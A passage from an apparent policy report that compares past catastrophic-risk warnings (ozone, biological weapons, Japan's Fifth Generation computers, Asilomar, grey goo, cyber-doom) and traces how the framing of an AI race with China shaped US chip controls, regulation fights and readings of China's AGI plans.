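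Substitutes also mattered, because regulation made them worth developing and the prospect of having them made further regulation easier to accept. DuPont had shelved its research on them around 1980, when new rules looked unlikely. In 1986 it said it could have some ready in about five years if regulation created a market. American producers expected limits at home, so they had good reason to want the same limits on their European competitors. But DuPont still opposed a complete phase-out in 1987, and the substitutes were not yet on sale, so the company's hope of profit doesn't seem enough to explain why the treaty passed.

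The United States also had little reason to fear acting first. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein points out in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) that government estimates of the cancer deaths avoided were large enough to justify American cuts even if no other country joined. In terms of the game models, restraint was the better choice whatever others did, so the trust problem that dominates arms control hardly arose. Poorer countries did need persuading, and the treaty gave them extra time to comply and later a fund to pay for new equipment. It also restricted trade with countries that stayed out.

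Great-power consensus explains little of the ozone case. The main dispute was between the United States and the European Community, but Belfield reports that Sears counted only the United States, Russia and China as today's great powers. The experts warned mostly of skin cancer and crop damage rather than extinction, and they offered a list of chemicals, a timetable and regular reviews. Corry would call this riskification because it involved long-term precaution and no enemy.

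The ozone treaty meets the hardest test, which is whether the danger itself has changed. A UN-backed scientific assessment in 2022 found that countries had phased out nearly 99% of the substances the treaty controls, and that ozone over most of the world should return to its 1980 level by about 2040.

### Biological weapons

President Richard Nixon ended American research on offensive biological weapons in 1969, as New Paradigms Forum's *Biosecurity, Biological Weapons Nonproliferation, and Their Future* notes. Scientists helped bring this about. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who knew Nixon's adviser Henry Kissinger, argued that germ weapons added nothing useful to a country with nuclear weapons but could give a poorer country a cheap means of mass killing. The United States would therefore gain if every country, including itself, gave them up. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg told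 the disarmament conference in Geneva in 1970 that new discoveries could make the weapons a danger to the whole human species. His appeal to human survival supported the same remedy as Meselson's appeal to American interests.

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans germs and toxins that have no peaceful justification, whatever technique produced them. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on weapons of mass destruction, assessed the treaty in *The INTENT Framework* (2025). The paper considers this broad definition the treaty's strength, because it can cover future inventions, and the lack of verification its critical weakness. A state can claim that a suspicious laboratory makes vaccines, and disproving that requires proving the state's intent. The paper also finds much less research on how to discourage states from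 developing biological weapons than on how to deter nuclear ones.

The Soviet Union signed the convention and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the truth only in 1992. The convention brought attention and binding rules but no inspectors, and the danger grew in one of the countries that mattered most. The convention may still have discouraged other states, and it gives governments a legal reason to object when they catch a country violating it.

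Warnings about germ weapons may also have advertised them. Three reports support this idea, and they differ a lot in quality.

The earliest case concerns Shiro Ishii, the Japanese army doctor who led Unit 731, which killed thousands of people in experiments and spread disease in China. Ishii supposedly read about the 1925 Geneva Protocol's ban on germ weapons and concluded that anything so terrible must work. Sheldon Harris, who wrote the standard history, *Factories of Death*, considers the protocol an important influence on him. But historians know the story mainly from later recollections, and Ishii had other reasons to promote germ weapons, including advancing his career. After the war, he and his colleagues told American investigators that they had been preparing a defence against enemy germ attacks, but they feared prosecution and had a motive to say this. The story is plausible, but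 the evidence is too weak to rely on heavily.

The evidence about al-Qaeda is much firmer because one of its leaders recorded at the time what had drawn the group's attention to chemical and biological weapons. In 2001 Alan Cullison, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter, obtained a computer in Kabul that al-Qaeda had used. It contained an April 1999 memo by Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, who wrote of these weapons that "the enemy drew our attention to them by repeatedly expressing concerns" about how easy they were to make. American officials had been expressing such concerns. In November 1997 the defence secretary, William Cohen, held up a bag of sugar on television to show how little anthrax could threaten a city.

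The memo shows that warnings attracted al-Qaeda's interest, but the group might have noticed the subject anyway, because a Japanese cult's 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway had been widely reported. Al-Qaeda recruited a few people with scientific training and set up a small laboratory, but it never produced a working biological weapon. The useful lesson is that Cohen could have argued for vaccines and hospital preparations without telling viewers how little skill an attacker would need.

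The reports of Soviet suspicion of the United States are the hardest of these to judge. Ken Alibek, a senior manager of the Soviet programme who defected in 1992, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues never believed Nixon had really ended the American germ weapons programme. But Alibek joined the Soviet programme only in 1975, after its big expansion had begun. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, argued in *Polyakov's Run* (2000) that the FBI had used a double agent to feed Moscow false reports of a secret American germ programme. If so, the United States may have helped to provoke the Soviet programme. Garthoff's case is circumstantial, though, and American deception can't explain how Soviet work on germ weapons began, because that work dated from the 1920s.

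A Soviet expert probably had more influence. In *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), Leitenberg and Zilinskas describe how Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading biochemist, persuaded the leadership in the early 1970s that genetic engineering had military uses and that the country was behind. Soviet biology had suffered for decades under Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics and had Stalin's support. A weapons programme could pay for its recovery. Ovchinnikov used a race frame to fund his field while his government was signing a treaty based on the humanity frame.

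Historians don't know precisely why most other germ weapons programmes began. Intelligence about an enemy probably influenced some of them, but the evidence does not support a general rule that governments start these programmes because they fear a rival's.

Preparing a defence can create danger too. In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory, had sent them. A later review by the National Academy of Sciences found that the genetic evidence alone could not settle the matter. If the FBI was right, the attacker got his material and skills from a programme meant to protect the public.

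### Japan's Fifth Generation computers

Americans feared losing a race in AI long before China was a serious competitor. In 1981 Japan's trade ministry presented a plan for a "fifth generation" of computers, which would reason with stored knowledge, understand ordinary language and run many operations in parallel. The ten-year project began in 1982. Its planners wanted Japan to lead in computing after years of following IBM.

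In *The Fifth Generation* (1983), the Stanford AI researcher Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned that the United States could lose its lead in computing. They argued that knowledge would become the main source of national wealth and that Japan had understood this first. They wanted a large national effort in response. Feigenbaum had pioneered expert systems, programs that apply rules drawn from human specialists, and had co-founded companies that sold them.

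Three large Western programmes followed the Japanese announcement:

- The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) published its plan for the Strategic Computing Initiative in October 1983. It promised a self-driving military vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help commanders manage battles.
- Britain began the Alvey Programme in 1983, with about £350 million from government and industry.
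- The European Community launched its ESPRIT programme in 1984 to support joint research by companies and universities.

The book can't have caused all of this. A British committee had already recommended the Alvey Programme in 1982, after officials returned worried from a conference in Tokyo, and the European plans were even older. American computer companies had also founded a joint research consortium in 1982. DARPA's managers had wanted a large computing programme for their own reasons, and Roland and Shiman conclude in *Strategic Computing* (2002) that the Japanese project helped them sell it to Congress. Feigenbaum and McCorduck mostly strengthened an alarm that others were already using, as policy entrepreneurs do in Kingdon's theory. Rival funders then used a civilian project in an allied country to argue for American military research.

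The Japanese machines never became a threat. Researchers built working parallel computers, but these needed special hardware and software at a time when cheap general-purpose machines were improving quickly. The project ended in the early 1990s with little commercial effect. DARPA spent about $1 billion over a decade without building the intelligent machines it had planned, although the money supported useful work on parallel computing and speech recognition. Enthusiasm for expert systems and much of the funding for AI collapsed in the late 1980s.

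The Japanese published their work and welcomed foreign visitors, so secrecy didn't cause this mistake as it had the one about the missile gap. Western experts could see what Japan was trying to do but misjudged whether it would succeed, partly because many of them were betting on similar methods. Inspectors can count a rival's computers, but they can't determine whether its methods will work.

The alarm most clearly benefited the researchers whose field received the money. It did not prevent the harm it described, because the Japanese project would have disappointed its sponsors anyway. It also did not backfire in the strict sense, since Japan did not speed up in response and nobody was hurt.

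### Asilomar, grey goo and cyber-doom

Biologists learned in the early 1970s how to join DNA from different species. Some worried that they might create a bacterium that spread cancer or resisted antibiotics, and in 1974 a group led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to pause the riskiest experiments. About 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed to resume most of the work under precautions that matched the estimated danger, such as sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. The US National Institutes of Health turned this advice into rules in 1976 and made them a condition of its grants.

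None of the feared accidents is known to have happened, and the agency relaxed the rules as evidence accumulated. Asilomar's admirers treat it as a model of responsible science. Critics such as the historian Sheldon Krimsky argue that scientists kept control by defining the problem as laboratory safety. Congress considered several bills and passed none. The participants also set aside biological warfare, at about the time Ovchinnikov was promoting the military use of these techniques in Moscow. The pause was easy to keep because it was short and required little sacrifice, and because few laboratories could do the experiments.

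The warning about grey goo was received very differently. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler imagined tiny machines that copied themselves until they had consumed all life on Earth. Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, revived the fear in a famous magazine article in 2000 and proposed giving up some research. The US government was then launching a large programme to fund nanotechnology. The programme's supporters had good reason to distance themselves from the scenario, and the Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley argued that Drexler's machines were impossible.

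In 2004 Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering found no reason to regulate against grey goo and recommended studying whether very small particles harm people who breathe them. Drexler said the same year that he wished he had never used the term. His warning had damaged his standing and probably made people less willing to consider his other ideas. But the publicity around grey goo was one reason for the interest in nanotechnology's safety, so it may have helped draw attention to the more ordinary problem of inhaled particles.

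Warnings of cyber-doom describe a computer attack that cripples a whole society. Experts have spoken of an "electronic Pearl Harbor" since 1991, and the US defence secretary, Leon Panetta, used a similar phrase in 2012. Sean Lawson's *Beyond Cyber-Doom* (2013) compared such scenarios with real blackouts, bombings and natural disasters. Lawson found that people usually cope and cooperate, and that modern societies rarely collapse as the scenarios assume. He recommended investing in repair and local resilience over giving the armed forces more power.

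Governments built weapons as well as defences. The United States created a military Cyber Command, and the National Security Agency (NSA), though responsible for security, left the public exposed by keeping some software flaws secret so that it could exploit them. One of its tools leaked in 2017, and attackers used it in WannaCry, which disrupted British hospitals, and NotPetya, which cost companies billions of dollars. Spies would have wanted such tools even without the Pearl Harbor warnings, so this may not be the backfire it looks like. The warnings may also have prevented worse attacks, which nobody can count. The record so far comes almost entirely from human attackers, so it is a weak guide to what AI agents could do.

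### What the comparison supports

| Case | Frame | Remedy offered | Rivalry | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | Shared risk, mainly cancer | Timed cuts in named chemicals | Commercial, mostly between the US and Europe | Binding treaty, and the ozone layer is recovering |
| Biological weapons | Humanity, with a national interest | A ban without inspectors | Military and intense | Binding treaty, with massive Soviet cheating |
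| Fifth Generation | Race | Public money for computing research | Commercial, between allies | Large programmes against a threat that faded |
| Asilomar | Shared risk from accidents | A pause, then laboratory precautions | Mostly between scientists | Rules tied to grants, no known disaster |
| Grey goo | Humanity | Giving up some research | Competition for funding | Officials dismissed it and studied small particles |
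| Cyber-doom | Misuse-security | More power and money for security agencies | Military and intense | New defences and new weapons, with no collapse so far |

Six cases without a control group can disprove sweeping claims. The biological weapons treaty came during the Cold War, so rivalry does not always prevent an agreement, though it may have helped to ruin this one afterwards. Talk of catastrophe does not always backfire, and a sober, well-informed expert can still start a needless race. The al-Qaeda memo shows that a warning can interest an attacker, but one memo cannot show how often this happens.

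The cases can't show that any frame causes success, because too many things vary at once. The ozone effort had united experts, good measurements, affordable substitutes and a country willing to act alone. Removing any one of these might have made no difference or ended the effort. The cases are also famous, and writers tend to pick them because each already has a moral. They leave out warnings that governments quietly followed or that everybody forgot.

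The size of the sacrifice is the best candidate for a common factor. The treaty on CFCs, Nixon's decision on germ weapons and the Asilomar precautions all required powerful people to give up something they could spare, and in each case experts said exactly what it was. Experts who want states to stop building more powerful AI are asking for a much larger sacrifice, so even perfect wording might not win them a treaty like the one on CFCs.

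## How the race with China became Washington's frame

In 2017, long after Japan's Fifth Generation project had faded, Americans again began to fear losing an AI race, this time to China. In 2025, the US government's national AI plan began by declaring that the country was in a race for global dominance. In the years between, technology companies, defence contractors, think tanks and researchers who worried about AGI all told officials some version of this story, often for different reasons.

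Much of this history comes from "When the Chips are Down", a 2026 paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, and from Liu's Transformer article based on it, *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The foundation Coefficient Giving, which appears in the history under its earlier name, Open Philanthropy, is Transformer's main funder and supports the centre where Liu is a resident journalist, as Liu discloses. Hashim edits Transformer, and Ó hÉigeartaigh has warned against the race frame since 2018. Their account is therefore partly a critic's case, but much of it rests on public documents.

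### China's plan and its American readers

In July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, announced that it wanted China to be a world leader in AI by 2030. American defence circles noticed immediately. In a sponsored article in *The Atlantic*, the contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS described a contest at least as important as the space race. The Chinese plan was ambitious, so the fear had some basis. But many Americans later assumed that wanting to lead the industry meant trying to build AGI before anyone else, and a government can do the first without the second.

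Some critics doubted that the race had an end point. The Intercept (2019) asked what beating China would mean, and objected that the space race had been inseparable from an effort to build nuclear missiles. *A Quantitative History of A.I. Research in the United States and China* (2020) looked at attempts to work out who was ahead, including one that counted scientific papers, and argued that such counts mean little unless one knows how the two countries' researchers are connected and who benefits from their work.

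Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, gave the most systematic early warning about describing AI development as a race. They thought such talk could do harm even if nobody was racing, because it made cooperation look naive. They also warned that a real race could tempt developers to cut corners on safety and make war more likely, and that the winner could gain too much power. They wanted AI researchers to describe the technology as a shared project instead of a race.

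Technology companies had already found that language useful. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg testified to the Senate about the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He warned that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would make America fall behind Chinese competitors. His notes for the hearing also included the counterargument that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri.

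The AI Now Institute, a critic of the industry's power, reports that opponents used the same argument against a federal privacy law, a package of antitrust bills in 2022 and an AI accountability bill. None of these became law, but Congress passes few bills of any kind, so they might have failed even without the China argument.

### A sales pitch and a growing budget

The *New Yorker* reported in 2026 that Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI, told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. When officials asked for his source, Altman said he had "heard things", according to Futurism's *Mutual AI Destruction*. One official who looked into the claim concluded that it was a sales pitch. Intelligence agencies found no evidence of such a programme, according to Kanchwala's *Sam Altman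 Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (2026).

This testimony describes private meetings held almost nine years earlier, and there is no sign that the government gave OpenAI the money, so the story doesn't show that Altman changed policy. If accurate, it is a rare case of an official checking a race warning before anyone acted on it.

Defence companies had more success, though this may only reflect better timing. The Pentagon's request for AI money rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Over the same period Palantir and Scale AI, which sell AI to the armed forces, urged the Pentagon to spend more because of China, and both won large contracts. Liu presents these facts together, but they don't show that the warnings won the contracts. One of the deals Liu lists, worth $249 million, dates from 2022, before Scale AI's chief executive, Alexandr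 Wang, told a House subcommittee in 2023 that China was outspending the United States on AI.

### From a commission to the chip controls

By then Congress had created the National Security Commission on AI to give it expert advice. The former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired the commission, and many of its members came from industry. In 2021 it warned that China's plans and progress "should concern all Americans". It recommended more federal research money, five times as much Pentagon spending on AI, closer links between the armed forces and AI companies, and tighter export controls on chipmaking machines.

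The Biden administration announced its export controls on 7 October 2022. They stopped American companies such as Nvidia and AMD from selling their best AI chips to China, as CSIS's *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI* explains. They also cut off China's access to the software and machinery needed to design and make such chips, and to the components needed to build the machinery. A year later the administration closed loopholes in the rules, according to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*.

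Several people who worked on the controls had come from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. Open Philanthropy funded CSET out of an interest in catastrophic risk, and critics of the controls often see these ties as proof of influence. The evidence of influence is much stronger for some of these people than for others.

| Person | Expert work | Government post | Evidence of a part in the controls |
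|---|---|---|---|
| Tarun Chhabra | CSET | White House technology adviser | Several former officials call him central |
| Saif Khan | CSET, co-wrote a 2020 paper on chip controls | National Security Council, from April 2021 | His earlier proposal, which overlaps with the policy |
| Ben Buchanan | CSET | White House technology adviser | Journalists name him among those responsible |
| Jason Matheny | Oxford research on extinction risk, the Schmidt commission, CSET | White House, 2021–22 | Mostly his job description and shared employers |

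WIRED's *Inside the Biden Administration’s Gamble to Freeze China’s AI Future* quotes sources who cited Chhabra's bureaucratic skill and determination. His role is the best-supported step in the chain because people who were present describe what he did, but their accounts don't show that CSET gave him the idea.

Khan's link is a proposal he published with his colleague Carrick Flynn in April 2020, "Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips". Flynn explained to The Sociable that China has to import the machines that make advanced chips, so cutting off the machines would force it to keep buying chips from abroad, and exporters could then refuse to supply the Chinese state and other dangerous customers. A year later Khan was working on technology in the White House. But the 2022 policy went further than the proposal, since it stopped sales of the best AI chips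 to the whole country, not only to selected customers.

It is less clear whether fear of AGI helped motivate the controls, as Liu says. In public, officials gave military reasons. The Commerce Department justified the rules by citing what advanced chips could do for Chinese weapons, including weapons not yet invented, according to Fortune (2023). An official could accept this reasoning without any view on AGI. The controls also can't have been a reaction to ChatGPT, though that is a popular explanation. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) reports that President Joe Biden had approved them by early 2022, and OpenAI didn't release ChatGPT until that November. OpenAI's earlier model GPT-3, from 2020, could still have alarmed his advisers.

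The administration was not united on export controls. Alan Estevez, the official in charge of them, remembers the White House wanting to restrict more products than the Commerce Department did. His boss, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, later called holding China back "a fool's errand" and described the controls as speed bumps. It took determined people inside government to turn a shared worry about China into this particular policy.

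### How AGI became the finish line

According to Liu, three ideas spread among Washington's policy experts after ChatGPT's release: AGI would arrive soon, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever built it first would gain a decisive strategic advantage. Together, these ideas recast a long commercial and military rivalry as a short race that one side could win permanently.

The best evidence that senior officials saw AI as a race with China is a January 2025 Axios column, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025). The columnists recalled that in private, Biden's top officials had mentioned ethics, misinformation and jobs but returned every time to keeping China from "beating us to the AI punch". The columnists heard this first-hand, but they were summarising the conversations and did not name the officials. The column shows that the frame had taken hold, but not who introduced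 it.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was one of the experts who openly made this argument. In July 2023 he told Congress that AI could pose extraordinarily grave threats to national security within two to three years, and that an American pause would only hand power to hostile countries. His 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace" proposed an "entente", an idea he credited to a draft from the RAND Corporation, in which a group of democracies would build AI quickly and deny rivals the best chips. They would then offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for joining, while keeping a military advantage over those that refused.

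Amodei's proposal combines a warning about dangerous AI with a reason to build it faster. It is coherent if democracies are more likely to use a lead carefully. But an official could use it to justify speed while ignoring the need for care.

### "Situational Awareness" and its critics

Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose case for racing relies on a decisive advantage and a safe lead, reached a much wider audience in June 2024 with his essay series Situational Awareness. He warned that the Chinese Communist Party would soon recognise the importance of AGI and that the survival of the free world was at stake. He called for a trillion-dollar programme to build data centres and power stations. Soon afterwards he launched an investment fund, also called Situational Awareness, which invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres and reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion. He therefore has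 a large financial interest in the build-out he recommended, although he may simply have invested in what he already believed.

Gideon Futerman, who co-wrote "The Manhattan Trap" later that year, replied to "Situational Awareness" within weeks. He counted 31 mentions of "national security" in it and six of "humanity". Of its seven uses of "existential", he found that only one clearly referred to AI endangering humanity, while three described a race with China. Futerman concluded that Aschenbrenner had presented the nation as the thing to protect and China as the threat, and that this framing made a race more likely.

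The word counts show what Aschenbrenner emphasised, but not whether he was right or whether any official agreed with him. The most serious objection to Futerman was that he treated the matter as a choice between stories and neglected incentives. If Aschenbrenner is right that states would be strongly tempted to break any AGI treaty, different wording won't remove that temptation. Another objection was that Aschenbrenner saw American leadership as a way to protect everybody.

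Futerman admitted that he had overlooked Aschenbrenner's passage on treaties, but replied that even if a treaty would be unstable, that would not make a race the best alternative, because governments could still use ordinary regulation, technical standards and other measures. He also thought that a programme run by the security services would have much the same effects whether its founders hoped to save America or humanity. Both sides have a point, because the game models suggest that incentives matter a great deal but depend on what governments believe about the prize and about each other. Writers like Aschenbrenner try to change those beliefs.

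Five months after the essays appeared, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to acquire AGI. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) reports that people in Silicon Valley had discussed such a project for years, and credits Aschenbrenner with bringing the idea into the mainstream. The commissioners may well have got it from him, but the only evidence is the timing and the similar wording. It is at least as plausible that the idea came through one of the commissioners, Jacob Helberg, who advised Palantir's chief executive and had co-founded the Hill & Valley Forum, which brings technology investors and lawmakers together to counter China's influence.

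The journalist Garrison Lovely soon pointed out that the commission's long report mentioned AGI only where it recommended racing to build it, and offered no evidence that China was doing so. The proposal was not binding, but it gave official backing to a claim that an intelligence officer had reportedly dismissed when Altman made it seven years earlier.

### One race, opposite policies

The day after attending Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Wang bought a full-page ad in the *Washington Post* telling the new president that "America Must Win the AI War". Trump needed little persuading, but his officials had a different idea of what winning meant. Several doubted that AGI was close. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction. David Sacks, then in charge of AI policy, said winning meant getting the world to run on American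 technology instead of China's.

Under that definition, the United States could lose the race by keeping its chips from customers. Sacks argued that Chinese AI systems should run on American chips, because a ban would encourage China to build its own. The administration announced that it would drop Biden's last and broadest export rule, IT Brief New Zealand reports, and later let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues see the H200 decision as a sign that Washington itself has not raced consistently.

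Sacks's reasoning is closer to the title of Khan and Flynn's paper than Biden's policy was, because his reasoning and the title both rely on China continuing to buy foreign chips. His reasoning also suited Nvidia, which called the controls misguided. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, became an unofficial go-between for Washington and Beijing, according to NUS BizBeat's *How Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang became a US-China middleman and changed everything*.

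The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 promised fewer rules, faster permits for data centres, more government purchases of AI and pressure on states not to regulate it. AI companies had asked for much of this. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its submission and used it to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data. Google wanted federal law to override state laws on advanced models. The overlap is documented, but the requests may not have shaped the plan, because Trump's advisers already disliked regulation. Krishnan had been a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and another senior adviser, Michael Kratsios, had worked for Scale AI. Like the CSET connections under Biden, these careers suggest influence but don't prove it.

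People with incompatible aims could all use the frame, because it leaves open what the race is to:

| Who used it | What winning meant | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's officials | The most advanced AI before China | Chips and chipmaking tools kept from China |
| Sacks | The world running on American technology | Chip exports and fewer rules |
| Amodei | Democracies ahead in powerful AI | Tighter chip controls and rapid building at home |
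| Senator Chuck Schumer, in 2023 | America setting the rules for AI before China does | Federal AI legislation |
| Opponents of SB 1047 | American companies ahead of Chinese ones | No safety-testing law in California |

Schumer's speech, which Abiri quotes, shows that the race could be used to argue for regulation, but the Senate heard the opposite argument more often. When he announced a hearing in 2025, Senator Ted Cruz said America would beat China by out-innovating it, not through "European-style regulations". Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Liu it was an open secret in Washington that people could "attach the word China to anything" and get it done.

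### The campaign against SB 1047

SB 1047, a bill that California's legislature passed in 2024, would have required companies to test their most powerful models for catastrophic risks before releasing them. Andreessen Horowitz funded a website, stopsb1047.com, that asked Californians to contact their representatives and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The firm's co-founder Marc Andreessen had already written that the greatest risk of AI was China winning global dominance.

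Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his published explanation, he objected mainly that the bill covered models according to their size and cost rather than how people used them, and his argument didn't rely on competition with China. Opponents had also warned that the bill would harm start-ups and freely available models, and several members of Congress from California had asked him to veto it. There is therefore no documented evidence that the campaign's use of the race frame affected his decision.

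Warning about a race with China does not always mean favoring deregulation. Anthropic warned about China as strongly as anyone, yet concluded that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

The argument moved to Washington in 2025. In May, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, whose supporters warned that America would otherwise lose to China. The Senate removed the ban almost unanimously, so the framing did not always work, even under a president who used it constantly. The American Edge Project, a Meta-funded advocacy group, ran advertisements that year warning that the country was in an AI race with China and had to protect its competitive edge. Its chief executive argued that a patchwork of state laws would give China a chance to surge ahead.

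### Whether the race is a fiction

In "The Most Dangerous Fiction" (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh went further than he and Cave had in 2018. He argued that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and that the story of China racing for superintelligence comes almost entirely from people associated with the United States. He did see an AGI race between companies, most of them American. He called the fiction dangerous because it could cause the race it describes.

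Others make parts of the same argument. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025) reviews the writing on this narrative and finds that critics accuse its promoters of exaggerating China's abilities and serving the interests of technology and defence companies. In the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), the historian Lawrence Freedman describes how states get locked into competitions as much by domestic pressure as by any real need.

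"Fiction" is too strong a word for the rivalry as a whole. Chinese leaders do call AI strategic, and Abiri quotes the computer scientist Gao Wen describing it in the *People's Daily* as a commanding height in the competition between major powers. Ó hÉigeartaigh's narrower claim, about a state-led race to AGI, is much easier to defend. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin similarly accepts that the competition and its risks are real, but thinks Washington has built its strategy on an incomplete understanding of them.

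### The case for the frame

The best defence of the race frame holds even if China has no secret AGI project. China's government censors its citizens, is modernising its army and wants to lead in AI. If AI could strengthen surveillance or shift the balance of power, other countries have good reason to prevent China from getting far ahead. Anthropic argues this in *2028* (2026), and adds that there is little time left to set the terms of the competition.

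Defenders also fear that limits would bind only one side. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a hawkish think tank, argues that American courts would make American companies obey an AI agreement, while the Chinese Communist Party could ignore it. It compares this to Soviet cheating on arms control. On this view, China is behind, so it gains from anything that slows everyone else down. This is a serious objection to a treaty without inspections, but a weaker one to a bill like SB 1047, which would have required tests rather than a halt.

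Chip controls are the frame's most concrete achievement. Liang Wenfeng, the head of the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, has said that his company's problem was never money but bans on advanced chips. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the House committee on China in written testimony that both the controls and a shortage of capital hold back Chinese laboratories. David Feith of the Hudson Institute cites an estimate that in 2026 Huawei will make only 1–2% as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States. Feith considers computing capacity China's main chokepoint, but warns that the advantage will last only if governments protect it.

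Some safety researchers wanted this result for their own reasons. Advanced AI needs huge numbers of chips, and only a few companies can make them, so whoever controls the supply can see who is training large models and can refuse to supply them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets out this reasoning and cites Khan and Flynn's work. Inspectors could one day use the same chips to check compliance with an agreement to slow AI development. The rivalry with China gave politicians a motive to build the first part of such a system, a motive that warnings about extinction might not have given them in 2022. The rivalry also helped AI companies and officials agree on guarding model weights, testing models for security risks and sharing intelligence about spies.

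Rasser and Wolf (2022), in *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls*, judged that the administration had got the scope, scale and timing right, but Kevin Wolf had argued for such restrictions at CSET and so had an interest in praising them. A fairer test is whether the controls slowed dangerous AI development overall. They probably slowed it in China, but American companies could point to the race with China when they asked for faster permits and fewer rules.

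The size of the lead also weakens the case for hurrying. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that America has about ten times as much computing power as China, and argues that safety rules would therefore not make it lose the race. Advisers who want to keep the chip controls because they work are implying that America has time to test its models. If the lead is large, the race with China is a much better argument for chip controls than for deregulation.

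### What the experts added

American politicians would very likely have feared China's AI without Altman, Amodei or Aschenbrenner. China's 2017 plan was public, trade and military tensions were rising, and both parties had other reasons to distrust Beijing. The experts had more influence over how the government responded. Former officials credit Chhabra with pushing the chip strategy through, and a colleague of his had published part of it before either of them took office, so the specialists had a proposal ready, as in Kingdon's account.

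The change of government in 2025 supports this reading. Officials who doubted that AGI was near replaced those who expected it soon. Chip controls loosened considerably, but talk of a race with China continued and, if anything, grew louder. The new officials used the rivalry to justify selling chips, and the researchers who had used it to win support for the controls could not stop them.

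## What China's government pursues, and how American framing reaches it

A self-reinforcing AI race requires two governments, and Washington has publicly joined. *High vs. Low AGI* describes how, in theory, treating AGI as a contest for survival creates secrecy and distrust, which then seem to confirm that the contest was real. Whether this has happened depends on what China's government wants from AI and whether American framing has changed those aims.

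### What the plans say about AGI

China's 2017 plan aimed to build a large AI industry. According to the OECD's *National New Generation AI Plan*, the industry should match its competitors by 2020, lead the world in some fields by 2025, and by 2030 be worth 1 trillion yuan and make China the primary centre of AI innovation. Some reports soon claimed that China had already overtaken the United States, but Triolo and Goodrich (2018) called this claim unfounded. China still lagged in university AI programmes, qualified teachers and the number of AI companies.

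Accounts of the plan's origin usually start in March 2016, when AlphaGo, a program built by Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. Arthur Herman of the Hudson Institute writes that more than 280 million people in China watched. That match is a better candidate for the turning point than the one Herman chooses, AlphaGo's defeat of the Chinese champion Ke Jie in May 2017. The State Council issued its plan only eight weeks after the second match, which is very little time to write a national strategy. Other accounts credit the reports on AI that the White House published in October 2016, which showed Chinese officials that another government was planning for the technology. The dates fit, though China already had industrial plans for robots and the internet and might have written one for AI anyway.

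If either account is right, American technology and planning influenced Beijing before Washington began talking about a race with China. An impressive demonstration may matter more to Chinese officials than anything Americans say about it.

The 2017 plan mentions AGI only under some translations of one phrase. One side in the online discussion *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5 year plan* points out that Chinese AI plans have used the phrase, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, since 2017, but argues that it means "general-purpose artificial intelligence". A system can be useful for many purposes without being AGI, which would match humans at nearly everything.

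The AI+ Initiative of August 2025, the most detailed statement of China's AI strategy, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, as Transformer notes. It focuses on getting existing AI into factories, services and government, mainly to help a slowing economy and an ageing population. China's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Rebecca Arcesati, in *China’s next five-year bet on AI*, thinks the leadership is even more enthusiastic than this and regards AI as unlike any other general-purpose technology.

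China's 15th Five-Year Plan, which was adopted in March 2026 and guides policy until 2030, refers to "exploring pathways towards AGI development". Concordia AI's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) interprets this wording as deliberately cautious, since it gives no date and favours no method. The plan also covers robots, software agents and models for single industries, so the government isn't relying only on ever larger language models.

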